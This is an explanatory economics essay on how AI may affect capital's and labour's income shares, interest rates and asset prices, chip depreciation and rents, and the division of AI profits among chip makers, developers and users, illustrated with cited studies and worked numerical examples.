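Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoid the problem by comparing factories in places with different wages. Because a factory's technology may itself affect local wages, they use wage differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. They find an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within a factory.

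The figure for manufacturing as a whole is higher, because customers also respond. When wages rise, factories that employ many people have to raise their prices most, and they lose business to more automated ones. In the simplest version of the model,

σ(whole sector) = (1 − χ) × σ(factory) + χ × ε

where ε is the elasticity of customers' demand and χ measures how much factories differ in their reliance on capital. With illustrative values of 0.4 for the factory elasticity, 4 for ε and 0.05 for χ, the sector's elasticity is 0.58, and about a third of it comes from customers switching. Oberfield and Raval's own estimate for American manufacturing is 0.5 to 0.7, also with about a third from switching, and it fell slightly between 1972 and 2007.

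Published estimates may even be too high. *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2019) collects 3,186 estimates, which average 0.9. The average drops to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias (journals' preference for certain results), the use of broad aggregates, and studies that ignore how firms choose their capital. According to Young, correcting for publication bias alone gives about 0.5.

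The table applies the formula for income shares to these estimates, assuming that capital's share starts at 40%, capital per worker doubles and technology stays the same. It also includes Piketty's range, as Oberfield and Raval report it, for comparison.

| Source | Elasticity | Capital's share after the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected | 0.3 | 12% |
| Knoblach and colleagues | 0.45–0.87 | 22–38% |
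| Young | about 0.5 | 25% |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing | 0.5–0.7 | 25–33% |
| Piketty | 1.3–1.6 | 44–46% |

### Housing, depreciation and Piketty's exception

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, scarcer capital should have received a larger share of income, but its share dipped. Trammell and Patel say this is the only evidence he offers for a high elasticity of substitution, and they list other possible causes of the dip, including unusually strict regulation of capital at the time.

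They also cite a 2014 paper by Rognlie, who argued that the pattern reverses once the figures exclude housing and account properly for depreciation and the prices of capital goods. With these changes, the capital stock and capital's share of income moved in opposite directions, as they should if capital and labour are complements.

Higher house prices and rents raise measured capital and capital's income together, even if nobody builds anything. Housing can therefore make it look as if capital keeps its earning power as it accumulates.

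Depreciation matters because owners can't keep the part of a machine's income that pays for its replacement. If 100 machines each bring in $15 a year and lose $10 to wear, their owners keep $500. If there are 150 machines and each brings in only $12, total income rises from $1,500 to $1,800, but the owners keep only $300. Extra capital therefore adds more to income before depreciation than after it. Piketty's argument is about income after depreciation, but the usual estimates of the elasticity are before depreciation. They would have to be even higher to support his argument than if it were about income before depreciation.

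Trammell and Patel argue that if machines could already have multiplied without more workers, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

### Why AI could break the pattern

An elasticity measures how firms respond to a change in wages with the technology they have or can readily get. Oberfield and Raval also consider firms adopting new methods when wages rise, and conclude that the elasticity would then lie between their main estimate and 1. But none of the factories they studied could buy a machine that did everything a worker does.

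In the invented economy of 100 people, the elasticity between compute and labour was exactly one while only people could judge. It became infinite once the AI system arrived and there was enough compute for both kinds of work. Even a century of perfect data from before then would not have predicted the change, so the old figures might give little warning of a similar one.

This is a good reason to doubt the old estimates as forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the change has begun. To find such evidence, economists need to look at the capital closest to AI. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* finds that, in a group of European countries, information technology and intellectual property together are gross substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a gross complement.

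### The Cleveland Fed's estimate for AI

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reach a different result for the United States in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, which treats AI as a separate kind of capital. They first compare the release prices of AI chips, adjusting for speed, memory and power use, and find that the price of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024.

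They also estimate that the stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, in 2019 dollars and adjusted for quality. That figure needs some caution because the investment data behind it include mergers and acquisitions, which can change a company's owner without adding to the stock of capital.

This series is too short to estimate an elasticity, so Luduvice and Pinheiro use American data for 1963–2024 and treat computers and related equipment as a proxy for AI. The two conditions that directly concern AI apply only from 2013. Their model first combines workers with a college degree and ordinary equipment, then adds AI, and finally workers without a degree.

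| Inputs compared | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Graduates and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI and the combination of graduates and equipment | 0.89 |
| All of the above and workers without a degree | 2.7 |

An elasticity of 0.89 is just below one, which makes AI a weak complement to highly skilled workers. Luduvice and Pinheiro conclude that the data give little support to the idea that AI is broadly replacing these workers. The estimate stays between 0.89 and 0.92 when they start the AI data in other years, and it stayed below one in all 1,500 reruns on reshuffled data. The reruns are weaker evidence than they may seem, because each search for an estimate started from a value below one.

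In Luduvice and Pinheiro's model, halving the price of AI eventually increases the AI stock by 89% and output by 1%. Each unit of AI then earns half as much, and because the stock less than doubles, AI's share of national income falls from 1.3% to about 1.2%. Graduates gain slightly relative to other workers. Doubling AI's weight in production without making it cheaper reduces output by 1.9%. That result assumes the economy has to rely more on an input it has little of, whereas firms that were free to keep their old methods would presumably do so.

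The model reveals little about AI replacing people directly. It compares AI with the combination of graduates and their equipment, and AI can do the work of people without a degree only by making the rest of the economy more productive. Using computers as a stand-in for AI also counts ordinary office machines and leaves out software, and nearly all the data predate AI agents that can do long tasks. Jerbashian's measure includes intellectual property, which may be one reason for the different answer.

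Studies of particular jobs also have mixed results. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others. In another, Aghion and colleagues found that French firms that adopted AI tended to increase their total employment.

### Has labour's share fallen?

Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income in the United States. The usual figure for labour's share is higher, at about 60%, partly because many measures also include part of the income of self-employed people, such as shopkeepers who own their shops. Measures that cover only private business also leave out some income that counts towards the national total. In Young's data for private industry, labour's share averaged 62% in 1987–2004 and 57% in 2004–2021. Oberfield and Raval (2021) reported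 that labour's share had fallen over several decades by eight percentage points in the whole economy and by more than 15 in manufacturing.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas mentions research that finds labour's share has not fallen at all if the accounting rules stay the same. A change in the rules can lower the share without changing anyone's pay. For example, statisticians once treated the work of a firm's own programmers as a running cost, but they now count the programs as investment, which adds to the country's output and to capital's income.

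An invented economy has an income of $100, of which $60 is wages. The table shows four changes that would each reduce labour's share to about 55%.

| What changes | Wages | Equipment and software | Monopoly profit | Housing rents | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $30 | $0 | $10 | 60% |
| Statisticians count in-house software as investment | $60 | $40 | $0 | $10 | 55% |
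| Firms gain market power and raise prices | $60 | $30 | $10 | $10 | 55% |
| Housing becomes scarcer | $60 | $30 | $0 | $20 | 55% |
| Machines take over some work | $55 | $35 | $0 | $10 | 55% |

Only the last row involves machines replacing people. The effect in the accounting row is at least partly real, because software earns income for its owners, but they spend much of it replacing old programs.

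Housing cannot explain the fall in labour's share of manufacturing income, because that income does not include housing rents. Faster accumulation of capital can't explain it either if the elasticity of substitution is below one, since more capital would then raise labour's share. Oberfield and Raval attribute a decline of 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010 to technical change that favoured capital. This decline sped up after 2000. Wages rose relative to the cost of capital, which offset part of it. However, they count as technical change whatever wages and the cost of capital do not explain, so it can include moving work abroad as well as automation.

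Market power is harder to rule out. National accounts do not list monopoly profit separately, so economists estimate what equipment should have earned and treat the rest as monopoly profit. An error in that estimate counts some of the return on equipment as monopoly profit, or the reverse.

Young's figures also imply that, if the elasticity is 0.5, capital became about 0.9% less productive each year, while labour became 1.6% more productive. Jones and Tonetti find a similar fall in capital's productivity, of 1% a year, for private business since 1950. A likelier explanation than worsening machines is that automation spread firms' capital over more tasks, leaving less for each, while people concentrated on fewer. This supports the view that automation helped lower the labour share, but it also suggests that the process is decades old and does not depend on AI.

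### Computing's share of income

Computing is the closest precedent for AI because its quantity has grown so much. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones and Tonetti compare this growth with the share of private business income that goes to the owners of information technology. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, according to official data released in December 2024. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if computing complements other inputs.

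New uses raised computing's share in the 1990s, but it later fell below where it had started, so a few good years for chip owners are weak evidence of a lasting gain. The latest figures are too old to show the effect of most AI spending.

### Workers along the supply chain

A factory with no workers may still depend on much labour. Suppose it sells $100 of chips. It pays $60 for materials, of which $45 ends up as wages at its suppliers. The other $40 goes to the factory's owners. They spend $20 of it replacing worn-out machines, and $10 of that is wages at the firms that build them. Capital receives all the income earned inside the factory, but workers at other firms receive $55 of the $100.

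Trammell's figure of about half for American computers and electronics comes from this kind of accounting. Trammell told Patel that the share has been very stable, but did not give the calculation behind it. Jones and Tonetti report that capital received an average of 41% of the income earned within the industry itself between 1987 and 2017.

If machines could run a product's entire supply chain, including the mines and the machine factories, capital's share of the income from that product would approach 100%. Trammell expects this to happen for at least some goods.

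### What people pay for human work

Imas's experiment with art prints offers some evidence on why buyers prefer human work. Participants paid real money for a print. Some learned that a person had made it, and others that AI had. They paid a large premium for the human print when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the value of the AI print didn't change.

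Imas thinks buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist, which disappeared when hundreds of others could own the same print. If that is right, the premium depends on personal contact, not just on human effort. Doctors and tutors might keep it, but factory workers making thousands of identical chairs might not. Imas described the results to Patel without saying how many people took part or what they paid. An experiment with one print also cannot show whether people would spend more on human work as everything else became cheaper.

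### Where substitution would show first

Labour's share of national income would probably be a late sign that capital was replacing labour. If computing's share doubled from 3% to 6% entirely at workers' expense, labour's share would fall by three percentage points, which is less than the difference between the two halves of Young's data. Housing, market power or a change in accounting could cause a fall of that size. New estimates of the elasticity would also come slowly. Luduvice and Pinheiro have only 12 years of annual data that bear directly on AI, and each further year adds one observation.

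Computing's own share of income should move sooner. If it rose well above the 4.3% of the internet boom and stayed there for years while computing kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, that would break with the pattern of the past quarter-century. The fall in price matters because a chip shortage could also raise the share. Even if prices were falling, computing might be gaining at the expense of other machines. Statisticians would need to follow wages along the supply chains of the industries that use AI most to find out whether computing was replacing people, and see whether capital's share there was rising from around half towards 100%.

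## Interest rates and the prices of existing assets

Capital's share of income could rise towards 100% while the stocks, bonds and houses that people own today lose value. An asset's price reflects what its future income is worth to a buyer now. AI could raise that income and still lower the price if buyers can get a better return elsewhere or if cheaper and better machines keep coming onto the market.

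### Higher dividends at a lower price

Suppose a share will pay a dividend of D next year, the dividend then grows by g a year, and investors want a return of r a year. As long as r is greater than g, the share is worth

price = D / (r − g)

If a share pays a dividend of $1 that grows 2% a year and investors require a return of 6%, its price is $25. If AI doubles the dividend to $2 and raises its growth to 6%, but investors now require 16%, the price drops to $20. Owners then receive twice the income but would get a fifth less if they sold.

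Investors might want that much because of an argument that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made in 2023. They expect advanced AI to push up real interest rates (interest after inflation) whether it goes well or badly. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have none. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A common formula puts this roughly as

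r = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

where γ (gamma) measures how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer. The formula leaves out uncertainty, which makes people save more and so lowers r.

If impatience is 2% and γ is 2, growth of 2% gives the 6% interest rate in the example. Growth of 6% gives a rate of 14%, at which the doubled dividend is still worth $25. A 2% yearly risk of extinction raises the rate to 16% and lowers the price to $20. If γ were 1, faster growth would raise r and g equally, so doubling the dividend would double the price. Share prices could therefore fall, depending on how people value future wealth, but shares would do better if their dividends grew faster than the economy.

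Higher interest rates reduce the value of assets most when the payouts are far in the future. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $55 at an interest rate of 2% and only $17 at 6%. If the $100 is due in one year, the same rise in rates reduces its value by less than 4%.

### What bond yields suggest about AI

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either investors did not expect such powerful AI for decades or markets were badly wrong.

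Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, although they should have risen if progress in AI raises interest rates. The falls came mainly around releases that brought forward the date at which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI. Leaving out any one, two or three releases did not remove the pattern.

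With γ = 2, the formula above implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to make investors expect slower growth, so economists have looked for other explanations.

The people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, wealth shifts towards households that own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to consume less. Shares would then have to return over 20 percentage points more than safe bonds, up from 6 today, so bonds could be expensive while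 shares were cheap. But in another model, Maresca (2025) found strong upward pressure on interest rates well before AI arrives, as households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a 2025 follow-up, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep to themselves, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that it matters who gains from AI. If investors think open models spread the benefits more widely, more savers would expect to be richer and would want to save less.

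Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a different explanation, which is that growth makes government debt safer. Growth raises tax revenue a lot but spending only a little, since the cost of Medicare, for example, depends on how many people turn 65. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. If markets fully accounted for this, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points, over ten times the drop they report in ten-year yields in the three days around a model release. Congress could undo the effect by cutting taxes, as it cut them after the surpluses of the late 1990s. AI might also undo part of it by shifting income from wages to dividends and capital gains, which governments generally tax more lightly.

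Low yields are therefore much weaker evidence against powerful AI than they seemed in 2023. Still, the reaction to model releases suggests that investors take the possibility seriously, because AI news moved the price of an asset with no direct link to AI companies. Share prices are even harder to interpret, since they combine expected profits with the return investors demand. Andrews and Farboodi also cite Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' huge investment that investors expect high growth but are very unsure of it.

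### When one robot becomes a hundred

Another blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects to the interest-rate argument that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". Machines can multiply far faster than the things people want to buy with them. Trammell's example of one robot turning into a hundred within a year needs only one more number to show what this does to an owner:

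return = (robots at the end / robots at the start) × (price at the end / price at the start) − 1

If one robot becomes 100 over a year, and each is then worth 1/95 as much consumption as a robot was a year earlier, the owner's return is 100/95 − 1, or about 5%. If each is worth 1/105 as much, the owner loses about 5%. An owner who leaves the robot idle loses about 99% of its value even in the first case.

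A bond that paid 5% would return as much as the hundredfold robot. Interest rates could therefore remain ordinary while the number of machines grew explosively. Most growth models cannot produce this result because, as Trammell told Patel, they treat output as a single good that firms can turn into machines or consumption goods one for one.

How much the owner's 5% is worth also depends on what the owner wants to buy. A ticket to see human dancers now costs 95 times as many robots as before. But goods that robots make may have become cheaper along with the robots, in which case even small savings buy a lot of them. Trammell thinks a high interest rate and rapidly falling prices for machine-made goods are much the same for a saver.

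### How fast AI chips lose their value

Machines also lose value through obsolescence. Trammell and Patel cite a 2020 study by Ostrouchov and colleagues in which graphics chips depreciated by 30% a year, compared with the 5–10% that people once assumed for capital in general. At 30%, a chip keeps about a third of its value after three years and about a sixth after five.

The share-price formula covers this case if g is negative. Suppose a chip will earn $10,500 in its first year, after running costs, and 30% less each year after that. An investor who wants a 5% return would value it at 10,500 / (0.05 + 0.30), or $30,000.

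Nvidia released the H100 in September 2022, so depreciating at 30% a year, it should have lost about three quarters of its value by now. Yet Patel says it rents for more than it did three years earlier. In early September 2026, the Korean journalist 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) that its rent had risen 22% in a month, apparently because companies that could not get enough newer chips were renting old ones. Two later EconoTimes reports, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), give figures for the autumn. The B200 in the table is a newer Nvidia chip.

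| Date in 2026 | Chip | Rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | H100 | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform for computing |
| 7 September | H100 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| 7 September | B200 | $6.75 | Ornn |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Index of actual rentals |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |
| 28 November | B200 | $9.52 | Price implied by the market |

These rents show that a four-year-old chip can still earn good money. They are not enough to test Patel's comparison with three years ago, which Patel gives without figures. In mid-October the typical advertised rate was 29% above the index of actual rentals, so using one measure for 2023 and the other for 2026 could produce a large apparent change even if rents had stayed the same.

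When rents stay high for longer than expected, people who already own chips get a windfall. If the $30,000 chip earns $10,500 in each of its first three years and its rent only then starts to fall by 30% a year, it was worth about $46,700 when new. After three years it sells for $21,000, about twice what the buyer expected. But manufacturers respond to the high rent by making more chips, and the windfall ends when supply catches up with demand.

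The lifespan a company assumes for its chips also affects its reported profits. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years subtracts $10 billion a year from its profit. Over three years, it would subtract $20 billion a year. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies assume lifespans that are too long. The H100's rents are evidence against his claim for now, but rents that move by a fifth in a month are a poor guide to what the chips will earn in 2028.

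### A boom that leaves its machines behind

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how investors could overpay for AI and still leave the economy permanently richer. The argument needs two assumptions. AI capital does workers' tasks, so for a while its return stops falling. And owners save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return:

required return = ρ / (1 + θ × wealth)

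ρ is the return they would want if they had almost no wealth, and θ measures how strongly wealth makes them save. The table uses invented numbers that follow the model's equations, with ρ = 12%, θ = 0.01, and each unit of capital worth one unit of wealth. Returns are net of wear.

| Capital | Return it earns | Return owners require | What happens if investors forecast correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
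| 20 | 10% | 10% | Capital stays at 20 |
| 60 | 6% | 7.5% | Capital shrinks towards 20 |
| 100 | 6% | 6% | Tipping point |
| 300 | 6% | 3% | Capital grows towards 1,100 |
| 1,100 | 1% | 1% | Capital stays at 1,100 |

The return stays at 6% while AI spreads through the economy. It starts falling again at about 308 units of capital, when power, data or firms' ability to use AI limits that spread.

An economy that starts with 20 units of capital cannot reach 1,100 if investors forecast correctly, because below 100 units the machines earn less than their owners require. But if investors mistakenly expect AI capital to earn an extra 5% a year, they bid up its price, which makes it profitable to build more. The extra return that investors must expect to sustain the boom falls as capital accumulates, from 4% a year at the start to 2.4% with 60 units and zero with 100.

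Meanwhile, disappointing results gradually weaken the belief. If the economy passes 100 units before the belief fades, the price of machines falls back to normal, but the machines remain and capital keeps growing. If the belief fades first, prices crash and the economy slides back to 20 units.

Interest rates rise during the boom because investors expect a high return on AI, and other borrowers have to match it. After a successful boom, rates end up lower than before because owners have become so wealthy that they accept a return of 1% instead of 10%. Caballero sees the fall in bond yields around AI model releases as consistent with this, if the releases make investors expect a richer economy with lower rates in the long run.

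In the hypothetical economy, wages more than double, although workers' share of output falls from 67% to 17%. Owners receive the rest, but five sixths of that goes to replacing worn-out machines, which leaves them with less than the total wage bill. They end up with far more capital, but the price of a machine relative to the cost of a new one is the same in both steady states. Owners who bought at the peak therefore lose money.

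Caballero has not fitted the model to data. If rich owners did not save more than others, the model would have only one steady state, and a bubble would have no permanent effect. Workers in the model always have jobs, so their wages never fall below the starting level, even if the boom fails. A real crash could put many workers out of work.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) also finds that more capital can mean a lower return. In its model, households cannot fully insure themselves against losing the value of their skills, so they save as a precaution. In a favourable scenario, automation raises the capital stock by 63%, and the return falls from about 14% to about 11%. In an unfavourable one, automation makes old equipment obsolete so fast that the capital stock shrinks by 20%, and the return still falls, to about 0.1%. A low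 return could therefore mean either that capital has become abundant or that it is becoming obsolete too quickly. The model fixes the price of capital at one, so it cannot show what would happen to share prices.

### Borrowing to build

The owners in Caballero's model finance the boom by consuming less, so nobody defaults when prices fall. Real firms that borrow to build can default, and the risk is greater when financing is circular, for example when a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

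Debt is especially risky when the equipment it pays for loses value quickly. Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with $20 million of its own money and $80 million borrowed through a five-year bond. If the chips lose 30% of their value a year, they are worth $70 million after one year and $49 million after two, but the company still owes $80 million. It can repay only if the chips earn enough before the bond comes due or if it has other income. The largest cloud companies have plenty of other income, but a smaller firm that only rents out chips may not. If rents fall, its lenders could be left with equipment worth much less than the loan.

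If the interest-rate argument is right, a company that has to replace its bonds during the boom may pay much higher interest on the new ones, even if AI delivers the profits that investors expect.

### Bonds, land and ordinary houses

The same change can help one kind of asset and hurt another. The effects in the table assume that everything else stays the same.

| Asset | Interest rates rise | Machines get cheaper | Machines go out of date faster |
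|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term bonds | Lose heavily | Little direct effect | Borrowers may struggle to repay |
| Savings deposits | Earn more | Buy more machine-made goods | Little direct effect |
| Company shares | Fall unless profits grow enough | Gain if the firm needs machines, lose if it already owns many | Lose if the firm relies on old equipment |
| Chips and robots | Fall | Existing ones fall | Existing ones fall, unless new ones are scarce |
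| Land and ores that machines need | Fall unless rents rise enough | Gain as more machines need them | Little direct effect |
| Ordinary houses | Fall | Fall if building gets cheap | Little direct effect |

Higher interest rates would sharply reduce the price of an ordinary house, because AI gives it no extra income to offset them. Suppose a house earns $20,000 a year in rent after upkeep, and the rent grows by 1% a year. A buyer who wants a 6% annual return would pay $400,000 for it, but one who wants 16% would pay $133,000. The share in the earlier example lost only a fifth of its value at 16%, because its dividend had doubled and was growing faster.

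If interest rates fall instead, as they do in the long run in Caballero's model, the house could gain value. At 4%, the formula gives $667,000. But if robots can build an equally good house nearby for $250,000, including the plot, nobody will pay more than that for the old one. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the world's most beautiful beaches but not family homes around Kansas City. They also point out that much of a city home's value comes from being close to other people, which may matter less once fewer people have to live near their jobs.

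A family that stays in its house still has a place to live, whatever happens to the price, and if its mortgage has a fixed rate, its payments don't go up. But if it owes $300,000 and has to move when the house is worth $133,000, the sale would cover less than half of the debt.

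## Who keeps the profits of AI: developers, chip makers or users

The value of an AI company's shares depends on how much of the wealth created by AI the company can keep as profit. A developer might keep most of it, or might have to pass most of it on to chip makers or to customers, who pay less once several developers offer similar products.

### From raw materials to a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer comes at the end of a long supply chain. Refiners supply silicon, gallium and other materials, and a few specialised firms build the machines that print circuits. Chip makers use those machines to produce processors and fast memory, which other plants package into AI chips. Data-centre owners install, power and cool the chips. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use them to train and run models. Application firms turn the models into products, for example for lawyers or programmers.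 *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists finance and training data as further layers.

Profit tends to go to whoever supplies the part of production that is hardest to expand. Suppose customers will pay up to $10 for an hour of AI work that costs $5 to provide: $2 for chips and $1 each for electricity, the data centre and running the model. If only chips are scarce, data-centre owners bid against one another until the chips cost $7, and the chip maker gets the $5 surplus. If chips become plentiful but only one developer has a good enough model, that developer gets the surplus. If suppliers compete and can expand at every stage, the price falls to $5 and customers keep the surplus.

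When a monopoly chip maker sells to a monopoly AI developer, customers can pay more, and the two firms can earn less in total, than if one firm did both jobs. Suppose AI work costs nothing to provide, and customers would use 12 hours of it if it were free and one hour less for each dollar added to the hourly price. A single firm that made both the chips and the model would charge $6 an hour, sell six hours and earn $36. If the firms were separate, the chip maker would charge the developer $6 an hour, and the developer would charge customers $9. They would sell three hours and earn $27 in total.

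A company that both designs chips and develops AI models, as Google does, avoids the second markup that arises when separate companies do these jobs. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counts this as a benefit, but warns that an integrated company could also deny its rivals chips, data or customers. American, British and EU competition authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement in July 2024.

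Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how few suppliers each stage has with an index that American competition authorities also use. The index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. The authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

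| Stage | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | 86% | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

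The index for AI chips is the minimum that a share of 86% implies.

Having few suppliers is different from having scarce supply. China produces about 99% of the world's raw gallium, but it is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so a lasting rise in its price would attract other refiners. Gallium is also such a small part of a chip's cost that losing their supply would hurt chip makers more than paying more for it. Electricity is scarce even though no single firm dominates American power generation, because a new generator typically waits about five years for a grid connection. A site that already has a connection can therefore earn a rent.

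### Electricity or social media?

In the conversation with Patel, Imas compares AI with electricity and social media, which nearly everybody uses. Con Edison, which supplies New York's electricity, is a monopoly, but the people and firms that used electricity got most of its benefits. With social media, the platforms kept the rents.

Part of the difference is regulation, since New York State controls what Con Edison can charge. Korinek and Vipra suggest that some of the rules for utilities, such as equal terms for similar customers, could suit AI too. The difference also depends on how easily customers can leave. Someone who quits a social network leaves friends behind. AI models look more like electricity in that respect, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people using it.

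Most innovators have kept very little. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarises a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators in American business since the Second World War captured about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. They captured about 7% at first, and then lost their profits as others caught up. If an innovation stays equally useful forever while the innovator's profit from it shrinks at a steady rate, then

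share kept = initial share × r / (r + d)

where r is the rate at which investors discount future income and d is the rate at which the profit shrinks. With r at 9% and d at 20%, an initial 7% becomes 2.2%.

Suppose an AI developer does far better and starts by capturing half the value of a new model. At the same rate of decline, it would keep about 16% of the model's lifetime value. If its profit halved every six months, it would keep about 3% and would have to keep releasing better models to stay profitable.

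Nordhaus applied the 2.2% estimate to the dot-com boom. If productivity growth in the "new economy", which made up about 5% of output, had jumped from 5% to 15% a year, this could have justified a $6 trillion rise in the value of its companies, but only if they kept 90% of the gains. The actual rise between 1995 and 2000 was close to that amount. Investors in AI could likewise be right about the technology but wrong about who profits. However, 2.2% is an average across all kinds of innovation, and some firms have kept far more.

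### Why there may be room for only a few developers

A leading model costs a lot to train before it earns anything, but each answer it then gives costs little. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on leading models had roughly tripled each year. A developer can spread this cost over many industries because the same model can check code, plan a holiday and edit a report. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest cost per customer.

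The number of developers that a market can support is at most

(yearly revenue − running costs) / yearly cost of keeping up with the best models

Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up. Six developers can survive on that surplus. If the cost of keeping up triples each year while the surplus doubles, four can survive a year later and two the year after that. If the surplus quadruples instead, eight can survive after one year.

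Fierce competition can reduce the number of developers further. If customers think the models are equally good, developers undercut one another until the price barely covers running costs, and nobody recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra thought prices were close to that point in late 2024. Many internet platforms went through a similar period of losses, and the few that survived could then charge much more.

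A leading developer might also extend its lead because its AI speeds up its own research. Suppose it starts six months ahead, measured at the normal pace of progress. Its AI doubles the speed of its research, while a rival's older AI makes the rival's research one and a half times as fast. After a year, the leader is twelve months ahead by the same measure. Korinek and Vipra expect such a lead to keep growing only if further progress does not get harder too quickly. The rival could catch up by renting the leader's AI, unless the leader keeps its best systems to itself.

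The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in May 2025 that AI developers had nothing to protect them from competition except access to capital (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*). He expected the models to become commodities, and companies to compete over the products they build on them. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI required its new investors not to finance its rivals, which suggests that it also saw investors' money as an advantage.

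But high costs keep out poor newcomers much better than rich ones. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months. The developer with the most computing power has not grown fastest, either. OpenAI has presented its lead in compute as a selling point, Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, and the research group Epoch AI thinks Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Yet Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that, after each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, though Anthropic's growth had slowed to about sevenfold by then.

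These growth rates also suggest that the market is not yet nearing saturation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on compute grew about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so revenue grew at least as fast as the largest cost. The comparison is rough, because the periods differ and the compute figures include the cost of serving customers as well as training.

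### Copies a few months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so data centres can compete to sell access to the same one, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Imas thinks a lot depends on how far such models lag. If they stay six to nine months behind the best closed models, everyone will have AGI within months of the first company building it. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were at most about a year behind.

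If AI progress speeds up, a constant six-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability, and customers may pay more to avoid the wait.

An old lead in AI quickly loses its value as prices fall. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), scoring 75% on a hard science test with an OpenAI model cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

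At that pace, a developer that kept its price fixed for a given level of performance would be charging 3.6 times the going rate after six months. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, which it attributed to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms. A developer can cut its price and keep its margin if better algorithms make the model cheaper to run, but if competition forces the cut, customers gain at the developer's expense.

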